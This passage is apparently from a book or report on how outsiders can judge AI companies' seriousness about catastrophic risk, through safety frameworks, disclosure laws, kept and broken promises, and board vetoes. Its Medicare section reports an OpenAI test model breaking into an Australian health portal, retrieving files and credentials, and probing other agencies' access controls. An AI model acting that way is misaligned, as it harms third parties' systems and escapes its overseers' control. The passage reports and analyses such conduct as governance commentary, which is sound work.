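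Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had a reason to limit federal power, because some officials in the Trump administration were hostile to the company and might have abused broader powers. But that was also a reason to leave the states some authority, and he suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. After heavy criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state law. When Wiblin was writing, Anthropic had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt the training of a model.

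## Safety documents and incident reports

A written policy is harder to take back than a chief executive's answer about extinction in an interview, because readers can compare the policy with what the company does later. AI companies write four main kinds of document about catastrophic risk, and each has predictable gaps.

| Document | When it appears | What it usually contains | What it often leaves out |
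|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear | Before any particular model, with updates | Capabilities that worry the company, levels of danger, planned safeguards | Figures, named decision-makers, outside checks |
| System card, a report on one model's tests and safeguards | With the model | Test results, safeguards, known misbehaviour | Models that the company never releases |
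| Periodic risk report | Every few months | An overall judgement of the danger, including from models that only staff use | The evidence behind the judgement |
| Incident report | After something goes wrong | What happened, the damage, the repairs | Near misses, and how long the company has known |

Models that only staff use matter a great deal for existential risk, because a company's staff can usually use its most capable model for some time before anyone else can. If that model did something terrible during that time, outsiders would have no system card to read.

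### What companies now have to publish

Companies began publishing frameworks and system cards voluntarily, but some governments have since made them compulsory. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any company that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. If the company also has annual revenue above 500 million dollars, it must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. Under the bill, a single incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage, a threshold far below extinction.

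The bill requires a company to describe how it sets its thresholds, but not to make them measurable. Since the company must obey whatever it publishes, its lawyers have good reason to recommend vague wording. A specific promise is therefore better evidence of seriousness than it used to be, because committing to a number restricts the company, and an indifferent company would gain little by doing so. The bill still lets the company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

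The public learns much less about models that a company uses internally. Large companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, but the bill exempts these summaries from public records requests.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of the Californian law but requires faster reporting. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours start once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't wait until it is certain. The fine is at most a million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones. Even for the smallest company with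 the heavier duties, a million dollars is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. One way to show that they comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but the public may see only a summary. The AI Office could therefore know much more than outside critics about how seriously a company takes the risks.

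Britain does not require companies to report AI incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the country's arrangements and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

Once a law requires a document, even an indifferent company will publish it, so publication is no longer evidence of seriousness. The Future of Life Institute noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A framework that a company published in 2023, when no law required one, is better evidence of its motives than a longer one from 2026. For recent documents, outsiders have to look for what goes beyond the legal minimum, such as a numerical threshold or a public account of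 the risks from internal models. Falling short of the minimum is still informative.

### Five questions to ask

In any of these documents, it helps to look first for a measurable threshold, one that the company's supporters and critics could apply to the same test results and get the same answer. They could agree on whether a model "answers 80 per cent of these laboratory questions correctly", but they would disagree about what counts as "significant help to a bioterrorist". Even with a measurable threshold, the company may have picked an undemanding number.

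Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell asking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. No existing test can show whether a model meets this standard, so a company that adopted it today would only be stating an ambition. Russell objects that companies go ahead without such proof, while admitting to risks of one in ten or worse that they can't justify.

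Outsiders can then check what the company has committed to do when a model crosses the threshold. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and concluded that the thresholds were effectively non-binding. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is not much better, since the company can call almost any response appropriate.

Readers can also check who judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. If the document doesn't name anyone, that person is probably the chief executive, who also wants to launch the product. The Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

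Outsiders can detect some false claims in a safety document more easily than others. Anyone can use a public model to check a claim about how it behaves. But if a company says it ran a test 50 times and reported every result, readers have to trust the company unless an evaluator or regulator has seen the records.

Finally, outsiders can check whether the document appeared before the decision it covers. If a company sets a threshold before it knows how its next model will perform, it risks the model crossing it. The company can avoid that risk by waiting for the results and setting the threshold just above them.

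OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does fairly well on consequences and badly on most of the rest. The April 2025 version defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical. The table's other answers about OpenAI come from the Institute's criticisms of July 2026. For comparison, the table also includes an imaginary system card that contains only what California requires.

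| Question | OpenAI's framework | A system card that meets only California's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a measurable threshold? | Not measurable enough, in the Institute's view | Not necessarily; the card only has to summarise assessments made under the framework |
| What happens when a model crosses it? | Safeguards, but no commitment to notify the authorities | The card lists the steps the company took under the framework |
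| Who decides? | A Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leaders can override | The card need not say |
| Could an outsider discover that it was false? | Only with difficulty, because outsiders cannot enforce the thresholds | Only with difficulty, because the company may summarise its evidence and redact parts of it |
| Did it appear before the decision? | Before release, but OpenAI assesses the risks of internal use after broad internal use has begun | It may appear at the same moment as the model |

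Real system cards from the leading companies contain much more than this. The Institute praised OpenAI for its external testing and Anthropic for thoroughly testing whether its models could do AI research by themselves or scheme against their developers. Those tests are better evidence of seriousness than the existence of a card, because the law does not specify which tests a company must run.

A company can score well on all five questions and still not take existential risk seriously. It could choose a measurable threshold that no model will reach for years, attach a drastic consequence to it, and get credit for it until a model comes close. A threshold that has already forced the company to do something expensive is therefore better evidence than a strict one that has never applied.

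### Late and missing documents

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public. It published the model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google told critics that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

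Both replies depend on how the company classifies its own product. The California Legislature later narrowed Google's excuse by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, whatever the company calls the release. The law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, so a company could still argue that a public preview is a test. OpenAI's excuse is easier to check because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, though companies don't always publish that figure.

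Other companies have published no framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute put the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral in this group. It criticised the Chinese companies for leaving the matter to government guidance. A company that does only what its country's rules require may be indifferent, or it may think that such decisions belong to the state.

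### The Medicare disclosure

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the answer and broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's later account that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

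Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament. The source for the September meeting and the 22 September call is Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the *Guardian*'s reporting.

| Australian date | Event | Days since OpenAI recorded the breach |
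|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The model breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 0 |
| Early September | Sam Altman meets Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, and by Marles's account does not mention it | About 3 weeks |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
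| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 30 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard | 38 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 41 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 43 |

OpenAI was responsible for the first 29 of those 43 days, and Australian officials for the last 14. OpenAI also sent news of a break-in by its own model to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

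The email was inaccurate despite the delay. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. But in a statement from later in September, reproduced by IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. Investigators may have found more in the meantime, or the word may have meant something different in each statement. Either way, an official who relied on the email might have decided that changing passwords wasn't urgent.

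The Australian government's first statements were also too reassuring. Marles described the model's contact with three other public bodies as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's system, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at a national statistics body.

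Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying, "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information, had begun notifying affected organisations immediately, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

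The case contains evidence both for and against seriousness. The Australian agencies had not noticed the break-in, and no law required OpenAI to look for it or tell them about it. The search covered 50 petabytes of data. A company that cared only about its reputation could have declined to look. However, OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, so even such a company would want to find any further break-ins before somebody else did. The delay and the choice of inbox suggest that nobody at OpenAI had planned how to report an incident like this. That looks more like incompetence than bad faith, but a serious company would have prepared for it, since its own framework was about models doing dangerous things.

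Existing disclosure laws would not have helped much. California law counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves a death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in appears to meet none of these conditions. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August under California law, or by 15 August under New York law. Even then, the report would have gone to an American state office, which has no obvious duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

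Small incidents are the ones outsiders can learn from, but laws that require a report only after people have died will miss most of them. For example, the stakes are low when a model finds a way round a refusal to look up skin medicines, but the same behaviour would be frightening in a more capable model with a worse goal.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government was already considering new rules by then, so they gave up little by supporting one. OpenAI's own promise was also loosely worded. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* that the company contacts an affected body immediately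 "when we're confident" that it has found something. He would not commit to a deadline and said that governments should set their own. OpenAI could have kept this promise in August by deciding that it was not yet confident.

Lehane defended the lack of a deadline by pointing out that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once. A company can satisfy both by sending a short warning first and the analysis later. SB 53 already allows this, because companies can amend a report after filing it.

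On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That is weaker than the account in Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), which said AI companies would have to report hacks. The recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government did not release the review's findings.

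### Good reasons for secrecy

Some information should stay private for a while. When OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the hole in the portal may still have been open, and a public announcement could have helped hackers find it. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a weakness after somebody detected it, and that AI had cut this to about ten hours. His figures are a reason to delay the public announcement, and an even better reason to tell the system's owner immediately, because only the owner can close the hole.

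Test results can be dangerous to publish in full. A system card that explained exactly how a model helped someone design a pathogen would help others do the same, so companies have reason to publish the conclusion and withhold the method. California lets companies redact information to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity and trade secrets. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The trade secrets exemption is the easiest to abuse, because embarrassing results are often commercially sensitive.

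Lawsuits are another reason for caution, because a frank account of a failure may become evidence against the company that wrote it. Lawyers for a company facing many claims will often warn it of this risk. Governments can reduce the problem by being more lenient with people who admit failures. Head Topics reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time.

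A company that withholds information for any of these reasons can still show hazardous results to a government institute or an evaluator bound by confidentiality, and then say publicly who has seen them. If a company cites security but has shown the material to nobody outside, its explanation deserves less trust.

### What silence shows

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest company to judge by its documents, because it has published very little. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence as its first product. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and does not include it.

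Most of the disclosure laws hardly apply to a company with nothing to sell. In California, the duty to publish a framework depends on revenue, and such a company has almost none. The duty to publish a report on a model begins when the company deploys it. The company could therefore train an extremely dangerous model in private without having to publish anything, although it would still have to report a critical safety incident to the state once it had used enough computing power.

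A company's silence about its research is very weak evidence either way. A serious company might keep its methods secret so that less careful rivals couldn't copy them, and an indifferent one would keep them secret for profit. Failing to publish information that wouldn't help rivals, such as what would make the company stop a project or who could order it to, is more telling. Suppose, for illustration, that among companies that keep their research secret, 50 per cent of serious ones and 80 per cent of indifferent ones would fail to publish such a policy. Its absence would then lower an observer's belief that the company is serious from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent. That is a modest change, and the company could reverse much of it by publishing a few pages that reveal nothing about its research.

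## Whether past promises were kept

Outsiders can also compare what a company promised with what it did. This test works only for companies that have made promises, and it can be hard to apply because arguments about broken promises in AI are often about what the company promised in the first place.

### How to keep a ledger of promises

Outsiders can keep a ledger that records each promise's exact wording, its date, where it appeared, any conditions, the deadline, what the company did, and a verdict. They should quote the original document and save a copy, since a company can edit its own website. They should also decide what would count as breaking the promise before they look at what happened.

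The verdict on each promise can be "kept", "broken", "changed before it fell due" or "cannot be checked". People will be tempted to count the last two as broken or kept, depending on whether they want to criticise the organisation or defend it.

A fair record also has to include the promises that nobody complains about. Fortune (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", in which two non-profit watchdogs used legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to question OpenAI's commitment to safety. Such a collection is a good place to find promises to check, but it can't show how often the company kept its word. Counting kept promises is also misleading, because many are easy to keep. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, for example, included promises to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, to update the policy regularly and to pause. A company that kept the first two and dropped the third would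 score two out of three, even though the pause was probably the only promise that was hard to keep.

"Changed before it fell due" is the most important verdict, because a promise that the company can rewrite doesn't tie its hands. Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a company $K$, breaking it openly would cost $B$ in lost staff and customers, and rewriting it beforehand would cost $R$ in embarrassment. The company will keep the promise only if

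$$K < \min(B, R).$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a five-month pause would cost a company $500 million, breaking its promise to pause would cost $800 million, and rewriting the promise would cost $50 million. The company would pause if its only alternative were to break the promise. But rewriting the promise costs less than pausing, so the company will do that instead, which means the promise can't make it give up more than $50 million.

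A notice period would make it more expensive for the company to rewrite its promise to pause. If changes took effect only after six months, the company would have to complete the whole pause. With three months' notice, it would still rewrite the promise, but would first have to pause for three months at a cost of 300 million. California's SB 53 requires no such notice and lets a company publish a change to its framework after making it.

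The ledger below has three entries, all of them disputed.

| | OpenAI's compute pledge | Anthropic's pause commitment | Anthropic and the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | No agreed text |
| Date | 5 July 2023 | 19 September 2023 | Unknown |
| Where it appeared | A company announcement | The company's safety policy | Mostly conversations that people reported later |
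| Conditions | None stated | Safeguards have fallen behind the model's abilities | Unknown |
| Deadline | July 2027 | Whenever the condition is met | Unknown |
| What the company did | Disbanded the main team in May 2024, but says it still upholds the pledge | Replaced the commitment in February 2026 | Built increasingly capable models |
| Verdict | Changed before it fell due | Changed, apparently before it fell due | Cannot be checked |

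### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that such AI could lead to human extinction, and pledged to the work a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Computing power is expensive and other teams at a lab want it too, so the pledge looked like a costly signal.

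OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They all said the team never got close to 20 per cent. It received far less in the quarterly budgets, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman then returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

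When he left, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. These accounts agree but may not be independent, because Kahn's anonymous sources could include people who also spoke publicly.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. That summer, five senators asked in a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the pledge for safety work across the company, not for one team. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI promised to keep upholding the pledge.

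The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, OpenAI pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Critics therefore can't show that the whole 20 per cent was promised to the Superalignment team. But in its reply to the senators, OpenAI also broadened the purpose of the pledge from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. In 2023, it had described its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate from the new effort. If that work now counts towards the 20 per cent, the pledge is much easier to keep.

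The schedule was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had spread the pledge evenly over 48 months, only about 4 per cent would have been due by the time it disbanded the team, so the low total is weaker evidence than it first appears. The rejected requests are stronger evidence because they show what OpenAI did when the team asked for more and other projects wanted the same chips.

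The pledge also covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's future compute. If the secured compute was enough for one year and OpenAI's use then doubled annually, the company would use 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 times that amount over four years. The pledge would then be 0.2/15, or about 1.3 per cent, of the total.

The Superalignment team did not get the compute OpenAI promised it, and never will. OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the broader pledge, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether it did unless it says what counts toward the pledge. OpenAI could let an auditor check what share of its compute counts, without publishing the total.

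### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise bears more directly on existential risk, because it was a promise to pause AI development under certain conditions. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Firstpost quotes the commitment as one to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

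The commitment remained in place through three revisions, until Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers competitors in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Under the new rules, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer), and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

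Anthropic also gave as reasons that governments had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first, and that safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level in the United States. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that the old policy had fallen behind the technology. He also doubted that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" when competitors were "blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience of what worked and what didn't.

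In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing a model and will instead rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. But he credits the company for saying so, because he thinks withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than breaking it quietly later or changing the policy without comment just before a release.

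Anthropic could have made its argument against pausing alone in 2023, when it already had rivals. It could have learned since then that the rivals and governments would not follow its example. On that reading, the original promise was a bet that others would copy it. The bet partly succeeded, since GovAI says that such frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But companies and lawmakers adopted only the idea of publishing a framework, not the promise to stop.

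Anthropic announced the new policy on the day it took effect, giving the public no advance notice. Its website lists versions of the policy, with a marked-up comparison beside versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not beside 3.0, where readers most needed one. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, which is hard to mark up, but a short table of dropped commitments would have been enough.

Six weeks after the change, Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. If the 2023 rule would have required a pause for Mythos, Anthropic rewrote the promise just before it would have had to keep it. The dates alone can't show whether the rule would have required a pause. Anthropic also judged whether its own safeguards were adequate, so outsiders can't be certain that the old promise never required one.

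Version 3.0 did add commitments to publish a roadmap for Anthropic's safety work and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders must review. These commitments could restrain Anthropic by making bad decisions more embarrassing, but they don't require it to stop anything. Critics of version 3.1 also say that Anthropic decides whether a report is "significantly redacted" and whether it covers a "highly capable" model, which partly determines whether the report gets full external review.

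### The promise not to push the frontier

Critics accuse Anthropic of promising not to push the frontier of AI capabilities and then doing so. This matters to people who joined or supported the company because they expected it to follow the frontier rather than lead it. But the evidence is mostly people's accounts of what Anthropic's leaders told them in conversation, and even some of the critics say the company chose its words carefully enough to avoid a literal lie.

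Without a written promise to check, the answer depends on which promise the critic has in mind. The versions below are hypothetical, and each gives a different result for Mythos and its successor, Fable 5.

| What Anthropic might have promised | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never to build a model with dangerous abilities that no earlier model had shown | The Future of Life Institute described Mythos's hacking ability as unprecedented | Broken |
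| Never to release such a model to the public | Anthropic released Fable 5, with safeguards, in June 2026 | Depends on how well the safeguards work |
| Not to push the frontier for the time being | The time may have passed | Possibly kept |
| Not to speed up the race | Nobody knows how fast the rivals would have gone without Anthropic | Cannot be checked |

More witnesses would not necessarily help. Ten people might remember the same reassurance because they all heard it, or because they have discussed it for years. They might also have heard a wish, such as "we don't want to push the frontier", and remembered it as a promise. An email or notes from the time would be much better evidence, and could turn the accusation into a documented case.

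Anthropic's critics could make a narrower charge that doesn't depend on the exact words used. They could say that its leaders knew employees or investors were relying on a promise the company had not made, and didn't correct the mistake. That would be a failure of candour, and records of what the leaders knew could confirm or refute it. Anyone who hears a reassurance that matters to them can ask the company to put it in writing, and would learn something from a refusal.

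### Promises made to governments

Governments have collected written promises from many companies at once, which should make the companies easier to compare. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight commitments that the White House secured from 15 companies in 2023. The commitments fall under three duties: to make products safe before public release, to keep models and systems secure, and to earn the public's trust.

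The White House commitments had gaps that a ledger would reveal. The seven companies that signed in July promised to apply them to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose models always stayed slightly behind the frontier would never have had to do anything. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Companies behind the frontier could then be covered, but a new model no more powerful than the company's previous best was still exempt.

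The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments only until regulations covering the same issues took effect. A company could now argue that California's law has replaced some of the commitments. A critic could answer that a promise to the federal government should last until there is a federal law.

Outsiders can check some of the three duties much more easily than others. They can see whether a company has published a report, but they need a definition of "safe" to judge whether a product was safe on release, and good security is largely invisible to them. The Future of Life Institute's index leaves out spending on the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) because companies rarely disclose it. The ledger entry for security would therefore have to be "cannot be checked", even for a company with excellent security.

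At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), still had not published one by July 2026, so both broke the promise. Outsiders can check this without inside information because the promise had a fixed deadline and the frameworks had to be public.

Signing can still improve a company's reputation. When companies without frameworks had signed safety commitments, the Institute's reviewers gave them slightly higher marks, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic". A scorer who gives credit for a signature should withdraw it if the deadline passes and the company has done nothing.

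### Four companies retreat

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified dangers. One reviewer said that OpenAI's updated framework allowed it to adjust its requirements according to what competitors did. The Institute concluded that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own pause commitments.

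The reviewers accused the companies of loosening standards they had set for themselves. One blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". That overstates Anthropic's role, because OpenAI adopted its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. More generally, the reviewers objected that if every company may relax its rules when a rival does, one careless company can release all the others from their promises.

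Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent people who share its concerns. This is a reason to check how the panel interpreted the changes, and to be wary of its view that a pause pledge must never depend on competitors. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the changes happened, since anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

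Retreating from their promises does not make these four companies worse than those that never promised to pause. Anthropic still received the highest grade in the index for its safety framework, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which had no frameworks, received failing grades. If critics punish broken or weakened promises more harshly than silence, companies' lawyers will advise them not to make any. The ledger should therefore also record which companies have made no promise.

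### What a changed promise is evidence of

A company may change a promise because it never meant to keep it, because it has learned that the promise was a mistake, or because competition has made it too hard to keep. People could judge between these explanations by looking at how the company made the change, but they usually choose the one that fits their existing opinion of the company.

| | It never meant to keep the promise | It learned the promise was a mistake | Competition made it too expensive |
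|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Shortly before the promise would cost something | After new evidence, even if nothing is about to fall due | After a rival catches up |
| Notice | None | Enough for critics to respond | Little, because delay is costly |
| Published reasons | Vague | Findings that others can examine | What rivals are doing, and what they would have to do for the promise to return |
| Replacement | Weaker, with the company as judge | At least as strict about the danger that matters | Binding again once rivals accept the same rule |
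| Laws | Opposes a law that would impose the old promise on everyone | Supports a law based on what it learned | Supports a law that would bind all its rivals |

Anthropic's change fits the competition column best, since its published reasons are mainly about rivals and governments. Anthropic also claimed to have learned from experience, and the new reporting duties are some evidence of that. But it gave no notice of the change, and the replacement leaves Anthropic to judge itself. Its record on legislation is also mixed, because the federal bill it drafted later in 2026 would have made it very difficult for the government to stop a model from being trained.

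Competition is a weaker excuse for OpenAI's handling of its compute pledge. It may explain why the company wanted the chips for other work, but not why it told senators that the pledge covered safety in general. If OpenAI had learned that the Superalignment team was a poor use of compute, it could have said so and explained where the compute would go instead. In May 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted more emphasis on testing the models under development. That may have been a sincere change of strategy, but they did not openly revise the pledge to reflect it.

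Competition only partly excuses a company for breaking a promise to pause. It was already clear in 2023 that pausing would put a company behind its rivals, and the promise impressed people for that reason. A company that withdraws the promise when keeping it would mean falling behind may still be sincere about the risk, but it has shown that it is unwilling to fall behind. Its best defence is that pausing alone would increase the danger. If so, keeping the promise would have been a mistake, but outsiders can still reasonably ask why the company made it and whether it said at the time that it was relying on others to pause too.

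Four of the leading companies retreated, so a retreat does little to distinguish a serious company from an indifferent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of serious companies and 90 per cent of indifferent ones would weaken a pause pledge under this much pressure. An observer who thought a company 50 per cent likely to be serious would lower that estimate to 40 per cent if the company weakened its pledge, but raise it to 80 per cent if the company kept its pledge despite the pressure.

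The retreats from past promises are more useful for predicting what companies will do next than for judging their motives. Several companies have changed promises that were hard to keep before having to keep them, so an outsider should expect a new promise to last only while it is easy to keep, unless someone outside the company's management has to approve the change.

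## Who inside the organisation can stop a dangerous project

A company's legal structure can give someone outside its management a say over its decisions. A chief executive can rewrite a safety policy whenever she likes, but she can't dismiss a director whom only someone else can remove. The structure can also outlast the people who chose it, so founders who worry that they or their successors will one day care less about extinction can give a veto to people they don't control. Constraining future leaders in this way partly addresses type shift, the problem that an organisation may change after it has sent a sincere signal.

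A real veto should cost a serious company less than an indifferent one, because a serious company would want someone to use it when the danger was great. Adopting one is therefore good evidence of seriousness, but only if the veto would work. Five questions help outsiders judge that:

1. Can the body halt the training of a model, or only its release?
2. Who appoints and removes its members?
3. Do they have a financial stake in the company?
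4. Who can change its powers or abolish it?
5. Has it ever used its power?

The first question includes training because a model may be dangerous even while only staff can use it. The powers to appoint a committee's members and to abolish it matter because they offer ways round its veto. A chief executive who can replace the members doesn't need to overrule them. A financial stake makes a veto expensive for the person casting it. Someone with $5 million of shares would lose $1 million if halting a model cut the share price by a fifth. Past use is the hardest to interpret, since a body may have left its power unused because it didn't need to act or because it knew nobody would obey.

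### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's original board did well on most of these questions. OpenAI started as a non-profit, and when it added a for-profit arm in 2019, the non-profit's directors kept control. They could stop any project or dismiss the chief executive, they chose their own successors, and the independent directors owned no shares. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, and Sam Altman himself had helped design the arrangement.

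On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff. Microsoft also offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them owned a share of OpenAI, which was worth over 80 billion dollars. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

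The directors gave way, though no court had overruled them, because OpenAI without its staff would have been worth little and could have done little for safety. If they had held out, the same researchers could have carried on at Microsoft, where the non-profit board had no authority. An order to halt a dangerous model could fail in the same way, because staff can resign, investors can withhold money, and a partner that owns the data centres can hire the staff to continue the work.

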